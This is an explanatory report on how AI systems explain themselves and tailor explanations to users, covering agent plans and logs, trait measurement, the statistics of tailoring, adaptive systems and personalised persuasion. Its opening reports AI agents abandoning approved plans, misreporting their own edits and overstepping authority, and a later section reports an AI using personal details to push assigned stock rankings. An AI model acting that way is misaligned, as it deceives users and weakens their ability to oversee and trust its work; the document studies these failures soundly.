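An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, so its user can see several kinds of explanation at different times. Before the agent starts, she may get a plan of what it intends to do. While it works, she may get short updates on the latest step. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude reports that a program never renews an expired login token and says it is about to edit the file responsible. She may also get a log that records what the agent actually did, and a final report that gives the agent's own account of it.

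Plans and reports are the easiest of these to read, but Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, found many complaints about both. They searched 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for cases where an agent hadn't carried out a task as the user expected, and sorted the 6,623 they found into 23 categories. In 11.5% of the cases, the agent had departed from the expected course, for example by abandoning a plan the user had approved. In another 10.3%, it had misreported its own actions. One user found that an agent had reported updating 15 files but had left one unchanged. These figures are shares of complaints, mostly from communities interested in coding, so they don't show how often plans and reports are wrong overall.

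A log is harder to fake but also harder to use. Mittal and colleagues note that products such as GitHub Copilot increasingly show the agent's actions, the tools it used and the files it changed. They argue that these records list events in order without relating them to the user's request, so the user has to work out where something went wrong.

In a second study, they surveyed 73 frequent users of agents, nearly half of them software engineers. They didn't ask which displays these users would like, and asking might not have revealed much. When asked to recall a time an agent had let them down, only 36 described a specific failure of this kind. Respondents recognised many more when shown written scenarios. For example, 13 of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

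Their responses to failures are more informative. People tended to start checking the work themselves after an agent misreported it, and when an agent overstepped its authority, they tended to restrict what it could do without asking. One participant now reads every change to the code "rather than trusting the agent's summary of what it changed". Another tells the agent not to write any code until they have agreed on the scope. These users seem to want evidence that doesn't come from the agent's account, and a chance to object before it acts.

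Mittal and colleagues propose similar displays but didn't test them. Before a consequential or vaguely specified task, the agent could preview the whole workflow in a dry run. During the task, the interface could group actions by goal and point out changes that might need the user's attention. Afterwards, it could show screenshots or a short video replay so that the user doesn't have to rely on the agent's report.

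### Detail that nobody opens

The main objection to all of these controls is that the people who most need the detail may be the least likely to open it. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, exhausted users described working on autopilot, and the researchers observed that users "often skip long texts and only read the first sentence". The paper recommends progressive disclosure for people who are tired or short of time, because seeing everything at once overwhelms them. But a tired officer who would skip a long text might also not press the button for more detail.

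The survey of agent users suggests that this could matter most when the stakes are highest. Across the 23 categories, the more serious people considered a failure, the harder they expected it to be to notice (a correlation of −0.61). These were opinions about written scenarios, so they don't show how often people miss such failures. People who had experienced a failure thought it was easier to notice than did people who found it plausible but had never experienced it. Some users may therefore learn where to look only after something has gone wrong.

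One reply is to base the default level of detail on the stakes. For a small, routine loan, the system could show a single sentence. For a large loan or a borderline refusal, it could open the ranked list automatically or ask the officer to confirm that she has checked the main factors. She could still change the level herself. Because the default would depend on the task, the system wouldn't have to guess how she thinks.

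Extra prompts would annoy some people, but there is some evidence that they would accept a few. In the Reddit complaints, taking consequential steps without asking accounted for 4.2% of failures, compared with 1.2% for asking unnecessarily. The people surveyed rated unnecessary questions among the least serious failures, at 1.93 out of 5. But an officer who must confirm something on each of her forty daily files will probably start clicking without reading, so the prompts would have to be rare.

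The system also has to recognise which cases are serious. A loan file gives the size of the loan but may not show how a refusal would affect the applicant. Opening an explanation automatically also doesn't ensure that users read it. Participants in Anik and Bunt's study skipped parts of the detailed explanations, and the triage pilot found no clear benefit from showing the explanation by default.

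The most important warnings therefore need to be in the part people see first. Like Xuan and colleagues, Anik and Bunt recommend stating an explanation's limits, and they suggest using a short label to do so. For instance, a description of the training data could carry a note that it doesn't show whether any individual prediction is correct. None of these studies tested such labels or compared a default based on the stakes with a fixed one, so it isn't known whether labels or a stakes-based default would help the officer catch a wrong refusal.

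## Measuring the traits and testing whether tailoring pays

A system that adjusts the detail of its explanations to the size of a loan can read that size from the file. To adjust it to the loan officer's thinking style or attitude to risk, the system needs a score for that trait, usually from a questionnaire or a short test. Each method has its own problems.

### Need for cognition

The standard measure is the Need for Cognition Scale. People rate from 1 to 5 how well statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems" describe them. Other statements, such as "Thinking is not my idea of fun", express a dislike of thinking, so researchers reverse those ratings before adding up the score.

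To measure need for cognition, the psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty started with 45 statements and kept the 34 that separated university staff, whom they expected to score high, from assembly-line workers, whom they expected to score low. A later version with 18 statements ranks people almost identically (a correlation of 0.95). *The Very Efficient Assessment of Need for Cognition* (de Holanda Coelho, Hanel and Wolf, 2018) cut the 18 to six. The six statements had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.90 in an American sample and 0.86 in a British one, compared with 0.94 and 0.91 for all 18. Alpha is close to 1 when people's answers to different statements are consistent, but it doesn't show whether someone would get the same score next month.

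Studies of AI advice often use even fewer statements. *Graphionale* (2026), which compared graphical and written versions of an AI's reasoning, used four. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) also used four, choosing those that correlate most strongly with the overall score. A very short scale can be highly reliable just because its statements are near-paraphrases of each other, so high reliability doesn't guarantee that the scale covers the whole trait.

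De Holanda Coelho and colleagues describe two cases where unvalidated short versions of the need for cognition scale seem to have failed. A two-item version written for an American election survey missed a moderation effect that longer versions detected reliably. A replication project using an improvised six-item version couldn't reproduce a classic finding about need for cognition and persuasion, but critics found the effect again with all 18 items. If a study using only four items finds that need for cognition makes no difference, the short scale may be the reason.

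The scale also relies on people's descriptions of themselves. Scores rise slightly with the tendency to give socially approved answers (a correlation of 0.22 for the six-item version), and an officer given the questionnaire by her employer has a reason to say she enjoys hard problems. Scores may also depend on timing. In *To Trust or to Think*, people filled in the questionnaire halfway through the experiment, when working with the AI might already have affected how they felt about thinking hard.

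### The cognitive reflection test

The cognitive reflection test uses trick questions instead of self-descriptions. One of the original three questions is how long 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets if five machines take five minutes to make five. The answer is five minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, but many people first think of 100. Researchers treat the number of correct answers as a sign of how readily someone checks their first thought.

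Weatherhead, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioural Reflection Test*, discuss two common criticisms of the test. One is that it partly measures skill with numbers, which newer versions address by using less arithmetic. The other is that the questions are now well known, and people who have seen them before score higher. Researchers disagree about how much this prior exposure matters. Large studies of repeated exposure found that the scores still predicted what they had predicted before, but a version with altered numbers correlated more strongly with related measures than the original did.

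The test is a poor substitute for the need for cognition scale. Weatherhead and colleagues cite a nationally representative sample of 1,003 adults in which scores on the two correlated at only 0.28. If both scores follow bell curves, about 59% of people would land in the same half on both measures, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The test also overlaps with risk tolerance, since people who score higher tend to be more willing to take favourable gambles.

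### The GenderMag survey

The GenderMag survey measures both thinking style and attitude to risk, along with three other problem-solving styles. People rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 9.

| Style | The two ends | Example of a statement, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude toward risk | Averse or tolerant | I avoid "advanced" buttons |
| Information processing | Comprehensive or selective | I research important purchases extensively |
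| Computer self-efficacy | Lower or higher confidence | I can use this technology with nobody around to help |
| Motivations | Getting a task done or enjoying technology | I make time to explore technology my job doesn't require |
| Learning style | Following a process or tinkering | I always change the default settings |

Hamid, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) explain the scoring in *How to measure diversity actionably in technology*. The researcher reverses the answers to some statements, adds up the answers for each style, and finds the participants' median total. Participants on one side of the median are labelled, for example, risk-averse, and those on the other side risk-tolerant. In a survey of 1,000 Microsoft customers, reliability was above 0.8 for information processing and above 0.7 for attitude toward risk. In another study, people thought aloud while using software, and 78%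 of the styles they voiced matched their survey labels, compared with the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two labels.

Anderson, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Human-AI Interaction for Diverse Humans*, used a longer version with seven statements about risk and let people answer "I don't know". They divided each person's total by the share of statements answered, because missing answers would otherwise lower the score. Someone who answered only three statements, all with a 9, would total 27, almost the same as someone who answered all seven with a 4. The adjustment raises the 27 to 63.

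The median split is a bigger weakness. An officer's label depends on who else took the survey, so the same answers could label her risk-averse in one bank and risk-tolerant in another. The split also gives opposite labels to people with nearly identical scores on either side of the median, and the same label to people whose scores are far apart. The method is still popular, including outside GenderMag. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), which used a loan task, split need for cognition scores this way. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) fed labels from the same kind of split to a system that chose what kind of AI support each person got.

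The risk statements are also mostly about technology. Someone who avoids unproven features will probably be slow to hand files to a new AI, because the AI is an unproven feature too. A link between this score and delegation might therefore show little about her attitude to risking the bank's money. The statements are still changing. *Measuring SES-related traits relating to technology usage* (2025) started from GenderMag's risk questions and kept only some of them after further testing.

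### Risk ratings and lotteries

The simplest measure of risk tolerance is a single rating. In the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, people rate their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. This takes a few seconds, but each person has to decide what counts as a risk. Someone who climbs mountains but keeps her savings in cash has no obvious answer. Some surveys therefore have separate ratings for areas such as money, health and driving.

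Economists often prefer to watch people choose between lotteries, sometimes for real money. In a well-known version that Charles Holt and Susan Laury published in 2002, people make ten choices between a safer lottery, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of winning the larger prize is the same in both lotteries, and rises from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. The safer lottery pays more on average until that chance reaches 40% ($1.76 against $1.60), and the riskier one pays more from 50% on ($1.98 against $1.80). Someone who cared only about the average would therefore pick the safer lottery four times and then switch. The later a person switches, the more risk-averse she is.

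The ten-choice lottery task avoids vague words like "risk", but it is harder to understand. Some people switch back and forth between the options, or even take a guaranteed $2.00 over a guaranteed $3.85 in the last choice. The stakes are small, and with only ten choices, one careless answer can noticeably change the score.

Bagaïni and colleagues reviewed 358 measures of risk preference, covering more than half a million respondents. They found that self-ratings were more stable over time than lotteries and other behavioural tasks, but that agreement between measures was low. Noise could explain part of this, or the measures may be measuring different things. So an officer who rates herself as cautious may not look cautious in a lottery, let alone when she lends money. If a study finds that risk tolerance changes the effect of an explanation, someone should repeat the study with another measure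 before a designer relies on the result.

### What moderation looks like

Suppose a researcher gives each officer one of two explanations, X or Y, and records how many files she delegates to the AI. The usual test for moderation fits this equation:

$$D = b_0 + b_1 E + b_2 T + b_3 (E \times T)$$

- $D$ is delegation, here the percentage of files the officer hands over.
- $E$ is the explanation: 1 for X and 0 for Y.
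- $T$ is the trait: 1 for officers in the high group and 0 for the low group. It could also be a full score.
- $b_0$ is how much the low group delegates with explanation Y.
- $b_1$ is how much more the low group delegates with X than with Y.
- $b_2$ is how much more the high group delegates than the low group when both have Y.
- $b_3$ is the interaction, or how much larger the effect of X is in the high group than in the low group.

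The effect of switching someone from Y to X is $b_1 + b_3 T$. With $b_0 = 40$, $b_1 = 1$, $b_2 = 10$ and $b_3 = 4$, X raises delegation from 40% to 41% in the low group and from 50% to 55% in the high group. The trait moderates the effect because $b_3$ isn't zero. The value of $b_2$ doesn't affect which explanation to use.

More delegation isn't necessarily better, so a designer needs to run the same test on an outcome worth improving. One option is the percentage of files the officer assigns correctly, delegating those the AI would decide better and keeping the rest. The points in the next example are percentage points of that outcome.

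### When moderation is worth acting on

If explanation X beats explanation Y by 5 points in one group and by 1 point in another group of equal size, the trait that separates the groups moderates the effect, but everyone should still get X. A designer who gave Y to the second group because of this moderation would lower the average score across both groups by half a point.

Tailoring can help only if the best explanation differs between the groups. Suppose explanation X beats the alternative by 5 points for half the officers and loses by 5 points for the other half. Perfect tailoring would then average 2.5 points better than giving everyone X, because half the officers would gain 5 points and the rest would still get X.

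Real tests put some people in the wrong group. If this happens to a share $e$ of each group, only $1 - e$ of the officers who need Y get it, and $e$ of those who need X lose 5 points by getting Y instead:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-e)\cdot 5 \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,e\cdot 5 \;=\; 2.5\,(1-2e)$$

With 30% of people misclassified, the gain falls to 1 point. The result is much worse if the reversal is uneven. If X wins by 5 points in one group but loses by only 1 in the other, the average gain is $0.5 - 3e$, where $e$ is the share of people misclassified, and tailoring does harm once that share exceeds about 17%.

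| Share misclassified | X wins by 5, loses by 5 | X wins by 5, loses by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| 10% | +2.0 | +0.2 |
| 30% | +1.0 | −0.4 |
| 50% | 0 | −1.0 |

A test's reliability gives a rough estimate of how many people it will misclassify. If scores follow a bell curve, a test with a reliability of 0.90 puts about 10% of people in the wrong half, and a test with 0.70 about 18%. A good need for cognition scale would therefore keep most of the gain from an even reversal, but a test with a reliability of 0.70 would eliminate the gain from an uneven one. These figures are optimistic because they ignore changes in a person over time. Using the cognitive reflection test in place of a need for cognition scale would misplace about 41% of people and leave a gain of less than half a point, even with the even reversal.

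The formula is too harsh because it counts every mistake as a loss of the full 5 points. If the effect changes gradually along the trait, the average loss is smaller, because tests mostly misplace people near the middle, for whom X and Y work about equally well.

A realistic reversal may be uneven, with a design having a clear effect on one group of users and a less clear, opposite effect on another. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI that gave financial advice on every decision with one that sometimes withheld it. Withholding advice made people who considered themselves expert accept more of the advice they did get, and tended to make the others accept less. The trait was perceived expertise and the outcome was reliance, not delegation, but this is the sort of pattern a designer would look for.

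### Why interactions need large samples

A study big enough to show that X works better than Y is usually too small to show that a trait changes the difference. Suppose $N$ officers take part, half get each explanation, and their results vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The main effect compares two averages, each from $N/2$ people. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is:

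$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The interaction compares the effect in the high group with the effect in the low group. That takes four averages, each from only $N/4$ people:

$$\sqrt{4 \times \frac{\sigma^2}{N/4}} = \frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The standard error of the interaction is twice that of the main effect. Halving a standard error takes four times as many people, so detecting an interaction as large as the main effect takes about four times the sample. Detecting an interaction half as large takes about sixteen times the sample, because the standard error must be halved again.

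For example, if the standard deviation is 20 points, a study needs about 500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a main effect of 5 points at the usual 5% threshold. It needs about 2,000 people to detect an interaction of 5 points and about 8,000 to detect one of 2.5 points. These numbers usually fall if each person tries both explanations, but an interaction still needs four times as many people as a main effect of the same size.

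The even reversal in the example is an interaction of 10 points, which about 500 people would be enough to detect. The harmless case, where X wins by 5 points in one group and by 1 in the other, is an interaction of 4 points and needs about 3,100. The moderation that would most justify tailoring is therefore the easiest to detect, so a large study that finds none is evidence against it, but only if the study measures the trait well. Misclassification multiplies both the observed interaction and the benefit of tailoring by $1 - 2e$. With 30% of people misclassified, the 10-point interaction appears as 4 points and also needs about 3,100 people to detect.

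Some researchers leave out the interaction term and test each group or condition separately, which can mislead. Anderson and colleagues compared software that followed a design guideline with software that broke it. They counted a gap between risk-averse and risk-tolerant people as closed if it was statistically significant in the software that broke the guideline but not in the software that followed it. In one experiment with 58 people, the gap went from 0.54 standard deviations (p = 0.009) to 0.37 (p = 0.169). The second gap isn't significant, but it is about two-thirds the size of the first, and so small a change could easily be chance. Only a test of $b_3$, which measures the change itself, can show whether the guideline helped one group more.

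### How studies of explanations report traits

To see how researchers handle these questions in practice, Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues (2024), in *Whom do Explanations Serve?*, reviewed 124 papers from 2017 to 2022 on explanations in recommender systems, which suggest things like films, restaurants or products. The papers contain 158 user studies, mostly with people from crowdsourcing sites and universities. Participants tended to be between 20 and 40 and to have a degree or be studying for one. Of those whose country the reviewers could identify, 44% lived in the United States.

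Researchers recorded age in 114 studies and gender in 105, but rarely checked whether either changed how the explanations affected people. They measured need for cognition in only 11. Most of the papers that measured it split people into high and low groups at the median, and only one gave the average score, so readers can't tell whether the "high" group in one study would count as high in another.

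Wardatzky and colleagues found 165 results, from 31 papers, on whether a user characteristic changed an explanation's effect. The papers reported such a change in slightly under half of these results, but in only 2 of the 17 on need for cognition. The reviewers considered the data too sparse to settle the question, and couldn't combine the results in a meta-analysis because the studies evaluated explanations so differently.

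The studies were also small, with the review's figures implying an average of roughly 130 participants. Under the same assumptions as before, a study of that size could reliably detect a main effect of about 10 points, but an interaction would have to be about 20 points, twice the size of the even reversal. The 15 negative results for need for cognition are therefore weak evidence that it doesn't matter. The two positive results are also weak evidence, because 17 tests at the 5% threshold would produce nearly one false positive on average if there were no effect.

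The review covers risk and delegation even less. It doesn't list risk tolerance among the traits, and none of its seven outcome categories, which include trust, persuasiveness and ease of use, is whether people delegated the decision.

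## How a system can choose the explanation for the user

Suppose a bank has a reliable score for the loan officer's thinking style. Its AI system still needs a way to turn that score into an explanation, and to find out whether the explanation helped. Conati, Verbert and colleagues, in *Personalized XAI for AI-driven Personalization*, describe the general method as an adaptive loop. For the loan officer, one round of the loop might go like this:

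1. The system collects information about her, such as questionnaire answers or a record of which sections she opens.
2. It infers a trait or a preference, for example that she is low in need for cognition or likes charts better than text.
3. It picks one of the explanations it has, or writes a new one.
4. It observes the result, such as whether she liked the explanation or made a correct decision.
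5. It updates its record of her and uses it on the next file.

The fourth step largely determines what the system learns to do. If it tracks whether the user likes its explanations, it will learn to please her. Tracking whether her decisions are correct may teach it to help her, but it often can't get that information until much later.

The system can also infer temporary states such as confusion or boredom. Conati and colleagues suggest that a system can use a person's state to tell when they need help and their traits to tell what kind. A system that detects only confusion might stop offering explanations. If it also detects that the user is a weak reader, it could offer a version with less text.

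The table compares four ways to build the loop.

| Approach | What the system knows about the user | How it picks the explanation | What changes its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Trait scores | Follows the designer's rule for each trait | A new score |
| Feedback | Her reactions and mistakes so far | Favours the formats that have gone well | Each new reaction or mistake |
| Learned policy | A trait label and her earlier answers | Looks up what worked for similar people in similar cases | A different case, or a change in her results |
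| Prompted language model | A written description of her | Writes a new explanation | A new description |

### Rules based on measured traits

Conati and colleagues derived possible rules from a tutoring program that teaches students an algorithm for constraint problems, in which a solution must meet several conditions at once. The program gives a hint when it predicts that a student isn't learning well. In one version, students could open an explanation of the hint, with three pages on why they received it and three on how the program produced it.

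Students who had this version trusted the hints more and found them more helpful than students who didn't. Three of the 11 traits the researchers measured made a difference.

| Trait | What happened with the explanations | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reading proficiency | Strong readers found the hints less confusing, and weak readers found them more confusing | Give weak readers less text and more pictures |
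| Conscientiousness | Students low in it learned more, and students high in it learned less | Encourage the first group to open the explanations, and find out how to stop them harming the second |
| Need for cognition | Students high in it spent more attention on the explanations | Prompt the others to look at them |

The first two results are reversals, so they could justify tailoring. But the study compared explanations with no explanations, and didn't test any of the rules. Weak readers might find the pictures confusing too.

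The rule based on need for cognition has less support. Some students looked at the explanations more than others, but this doesn't show that the others would have learned more by looking more. Conati and colleagues also cite a study in which 71 people made playlists with a music recommender. People low in need for cognition were more confident in their playlists when the recommender could explain its suggestions. That is a reason to offer them explanations, though their confidence doesn't show that their playlists were better.

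These rules need a trait score, and few people will fill in questionnaires before using a program. Conati and colleagues therefore tried to predict traits from behaviour. Using eye-tracking, they predicted whether music listeners were high or low in need for cognition with 67% accuracy, but only after most of the session. In the tutoring program, they predicted reading proficiency from eye-tracking with 68% accuracy after 30 seconds, and conscientiousness from students' actions with 85% accuracy after about two minutes.

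A late prediction would be less of a problem for the loan officer, who uses the same system every day. But at 67% accuracy, misclassifying users would remove about two-thirds of the benefit of tailoring, even if the two groups needed opposite explanations.

### Learning from a person's feedback

A system can also learn directly from how someone responds to different explanations, without relying on their traits. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* describes a test of this in a driving simulator. Participants directed a self-driving car through a small city. At each junction, an AI suggested a direction and explained it with a sentence, a decision tree, or a picture of the road with the important parts highlighted. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and their explanations contained a giveaway, such as a mention of the weather, which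 participants had learned to look for. After each choice, participants said whether they wanted more explanations of that kind.

In the first experiment, 30 people tried all three formats. They liked the sentences best, and accepted fewer wrong suggestions with sentences than with pictures. The decision trees took longest to read but led to the fewest consecutive mistakes. The researchers found no sign that people did best with the format they preferred, so a system couldn't choose a format by preference alone.

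For the second experiment, the researchers built a system that kept two records of each person, one of her approval and one of her mistakes. From each record, it worked out a penalty for every format:

$$\text{penalty} = \frac{1}{m} \times n_{-} \times \frac{n}{n_{+}}$$

Here $n$ is how often the person has seen the format, $n_-$ how often it went badly, $n_+$ how often it went well, and $m$ the number of formats that have gone badly at least once. The system then chose a format at random, with probability proportional to $e^{-\text{penalty}}$, so formats with higher penalties came up less often.

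Suppose a user has seen each format ten times and made one mistake with sentences, two with trees and four with pictures. The penalties are 0.37, 0.83 and 2.22. If the system used only her mistakes, it would show her a sentence 56% of the time, a tree 35% and a picture 9%. Suppose also that her approval record is the reverse, because she likes pictures and dislikes sentences. If the system used only approval, it would show her a picture 56% of the time and a sentence 9%.

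The system combined the two sets of probabilities:

$$P = \lambda P_{\text{approval}} + (1-\lambda) P_{\text{mistakes}}$$

The system set $\lambda$ using a neural network's prediction of which way the person would turn. $\lambda$ was high, giving her preferences more weight, when she was likely to go the right way, and low when she was likely to make a mistake. In the example, a $\lambda$ of 0.9 gives her a picture 51% of the time and a sentence 14%, while a $\lambda$ of 0.1 gives her a picture 14% of the time and a sentence 51%.

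Sixty people each used this balanced system and one of four alternatives, so each comparison probably involved only about 15 people.

| Alternative | How the balanced system compared |
|---|---|
| Random choice of format | People preferred the balanced system and accepted fewer wrong suggestions |
| Approval only | People accepted fewer wrong suggestions and took shorter routes, but gave less positive feedback along the way |
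| Mistakes only | No clear difference |
| Sentences for everyone | No clear difference |

The system that followed people's preferences won more approval at each junction but left them worse at spotting bad advice. The last row matters most for tailoring, because the balanced system didn't clearly beat giving everyone the best single format. The experiment also had too few people to show that the two were equally good. The researchers point out that designers often don't know the best format in advance, and that the balanced system would save them from running a study to find it. That would be useful, but less so than better decisions.

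Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay (2023) argue in *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study Measuring Diverse Explainability* against giving everyone the format that most people prefer, because some people strongly preferred a different one. But letting users choose from a menu would also give those people the format they like.

The method would be hard to use in a bank. In the simulator, the system had the correct direction for every junction, so it could count mistakes immediately. A bank may wait years to find out whether an approved loan was good, and it never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Without that information, the system could learn only from the officer's approval.

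### Learning from earlier users

A system can also learn from earlier users which kind of help suits which person and case. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes a system that does this with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions earn the most reward in each situation. The resulting set of choices is called a policy.

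Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person. The system could give them no help, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both. It described each situation by five things:

- whether the participant was high or low in need for cognition
- which of four considerations decided the question, such as safety or the person's goal
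- whether the AI's advice was right
- how well the participant had done so far on that consideration
- how well she had done on three questions at the start

The first consideration-related item has four possible values and the others have two each, which makes 64 situations. To collect data, the researchers gave 142 people randomly chosen help on 24 questions each. The program then estimated a value $Q$ for each kind of help $a$ in each situation $s$ by repeatedly applying this update:

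$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The reward is $r$, the next situation is $s'$, $\alpha$ sets the size of each adjustment, and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. The reward itself combined two goals:

$$r = (1-w)\,p + w\,d$$

Here $p$ is 1 if the participant answered correctly and 0 otherwise, $d$ is 1 if they correctly answered a later question on the same consideration without help and 0 otherwise, and $w$ is the weight on learning.

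For the policy that aimed only at accuracy, the researchers set both $w$ and $\gamma$ to zero. Each update then moves $Q$ towards 1 after a correct answer and towards 0 after a wrong one. In effect, the program estimates how often people answered correctly with each kind of help, and the policy picks the kind with the highest estimate. The data were limited, averaging about 13 answers for each combination of situation and help.

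The researchers tested the policies on 316 people and then on another 964. In both experiments, people high and low in need for cognition made more correct decisions with the accuracy policy than when they always saw a recommendation and an explanation. In the second experiment, people low in need for cognition got 77% of decisions right, compared with 73% for the AI alone.

Learning was harder to improve. In the first experiment, people low in need for cognition learned more with the policy designed for learning than with the accuracy policy, but no more than people who always saw a recommendation and an explanation. In the second experiment, the policies did not reliably affect learning.

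The accuracy policy worked mainly by withholding the AI's advice when it was wrong, which was possible only because the researchers had supplied that information. A real system would have to estimate how likely its advice is to be right, and that estimate may be poor. The trait also seems to have added little, since the accuracy policies for the two groups didn't differ reliably (p = 0.10) and neither experiment included a policy that ignored the trait. The results therefore support adapting help to the case more than adapting it to the person.

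The policies did show one difference between the groups. When the AI was wrong, the accuracy policy for people low in need for cognition sometimes offered the button instead of no help. This group had pressed the button only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the high group, so offering it to them was often much the same as offering nothing.

### Telling a language model about the user

A language model can write a different explanation for each person without needing prepared versions. Anderson, Piorkowski and colleagues (2025) tested this in *An LLM's Attempts to Adapt to Diverse Software Engineers' Problem-Solving Styles* with 53 software engineers who had never used COBOL, an old programming language.

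The researchers used Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, with 11 different prompts. One prompt had no information about the user. Each of the other ten described a user at one end of one of the five styles in the GenderMag survey. One, for example, described the user as more risk-tolerant than their peers and listed survey statements that such a person would probably agree or disagree with. The researchers didn't tell the model how to change its explanation.

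With each prompt, the model explained three short programs. One generated Fibonacci numbers, another contained an infinite loop, and the third played rock-paper-scissors. The researchers had renamed the variables so the names wouldn't reveal what the programs did.

Each engineer represented one end of one of the five styles and saw three explanations, each of a different program. One explanation was unadapted, one was adapted to the engineer's end of the style, and one was adapted to the opposite end. The engineers talked through each explanation for up to 15 minutes and rated how it made them feel, how much they trusted it, how much effort it took and how useful it was.

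The table shows how the ratings compared with those for the unadapted explanation. Groups it doesn't mention showed no overall change.

| Style | Matched explanation | Explanation for the opposite style |
|---|---|---|
| Learning style | Better for both groups | Better for tinkerers |
| Computer self-efficacy | Better for less confident engineers | Worse for both groups |
| Attitude toward risk | Better for risk-tolerant engineers | No overall change |
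| Information processing | Worse for comprehensive processors | No overall change |
| Motivations | Worse for technology enthusiasts | Worse for both groups |

Learning style looks like the best case for tailoring, but giving everyone the step-by-step explanation would have worked nearly as well. Matching the explanation to learning style raised 12 of the average ratings among engineers who like to learn step by step, and 11 among those who like to tinker. The step-by-step explanation also raised 10 of the tinkerers' ratings. It told readers what each section of the program was for, so it may simply have been a better explanation.

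Other adaptations mostly changed the tone. The version for less confident engineers began, "Don't worry if you're not familiar with COBOL", and one of them appreciated the reassurance. The version for technology enthusiasts greeted one engineer as a COBOL enthusiast, but the engineer objected that a COBOL enthusiast wouldn't need a language model to explain the code. Another engineer enjoyed a friendly greeting but felt manipulated by it, saying "they got me with the psychology".

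The evidence is weak. With 53 people spread over five styles, each group had only about five members. Anderson and colleagues didn't use significance tests, but counted a difference if the average rating moved by at least 10% of the scale. In a group of five, one person could cause that if their rating moved by half the scale. They also didn't test whether the engineers understood the programs, so a better rating might reflect a friendlier tone.

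The results for information processing have another problem, because the paper's appendix gives the same prompt for selective and comprehensive processors. Comprehensive processors rated the matched explanation worse than the unadapted one, and the opposite explanation about the same as the unadapted one. The repeated prompt may be a copying mistake in the appendix, but if the model received the prompts as printed, the matched and opposite explanations came from identical instructions. The difference in their ratings would then be due to chance or to the programs rather than to matching.

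### Whether a fitted explanation informs or persuades

The engineer who felt manipulated raises a more serious objection to tailoring, which is that an explanation that fits a user well might make them more likely to agree with the AI without helping them understand anything.

In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) tested how personalised advice affects people's decisions. They asked 240 American adults with investing experience to rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The researchers chose stocks that people could reasonably put in any order. They gave the AI one of the six possible rankings to argue for, regardless of what the participant thought.

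The study varied two kinds of personalisation separately. With style-based personalisation, the AI matched its tone, length and hedging to the participant's personality. With context-based personalisation, it linked its arguments to the participant's life, including their job, age, income and values. The facts about the stocks and the order of the arguments stayed the same.

| | Style-based: without | Style-based: with | Context-based: without | Context-based: with |
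|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 40.8% | 53.3% | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Felt influenced by the AI (1–7) | 4.79 | 4.86 | 4.46 | 5.20 |
| Thought the AI's ranking was right (1–7) | 5.46 | 5.35 | 5.38 | 5.42 |

Context-based personalisation made people much more likely to change their ranking, and roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking. After correction for multiple tests, style-based personalisation had no significant effect on whether people changed their ranking. Neither kind detectably changed how intelligent, likeable or trustworthy people found the AI. A company that only surveyed its users could therefore miss a large effect on their decisions.

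The AI did not choose a ranking of stocks to suit each person. It used details of the person's life to support whichever ranking the researchers had given it, and people still moved towards that ranking. This is good evidence that personal details can persuade people without showing them which option suits them. Part of the effect may have arisen because relating a stock to someone's circumstances can be informative. For example, a person close to retirement may have good reason to avoid a risky stock.

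Rahman and colleagues also argue that people recognised the AI's influence but didn't resist it. This claim is less certain, because participants rated the influence after ranking the stocks a second time. Some may have reported feeling influenced because they knew they had just changed their minds.

The experiment is only a partial guide to explanations fitted to cognitive style. The AI was trying to win an argument, participants had no money at stake, and 26.7% of people changed their ranking even without either kind of personalisation. Style-based personalisation is the closer comparison. It had no reliable effect on decisions, but it was also much subtler than context-based personalisation. It raised people's ratings of how well the AI matched their way of communicating by about half a point out of seven, while context-based personalisation raised ratings of how well the AI tailored its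 advice to them by more than two points.

A loan system could still use the officer's traits in a similar way. If it knew she was cautious, it could present every refusal as a way to avoid a loss. She might then agree with more refusals, including wrong ones. A bank would have to check for this by testing whether fitted explanations make officers follow wrong recommendations more often. The stock experiment couldn't test that because none of its rankings was wrong. The driving simulator did include wrong suggestions, and people accepted more of them when the system chose explanations based only on users' approval.

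Rahman and colleagues propose that an AI adviser should show which outcome it is arguing for, whose interests that serves and which personal details it has used. They also suggest showing an unpersonalised version for comparison and letting people remove details about themselves. They didn't test these safeguards, and they cite other studies in which telling people about personalisation didn't remove its effect.

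### Privacy and wrong guesses

All four approaches need information about the person, and some of it is sensitive. An eye tracker records where the officer looks throughout the day. A bank that stored her need-for-cognition score could use it when deciding on promotions, although she supplied it to get better explanations. If the system works out her traits from her clicks, she might not know that it has a score.

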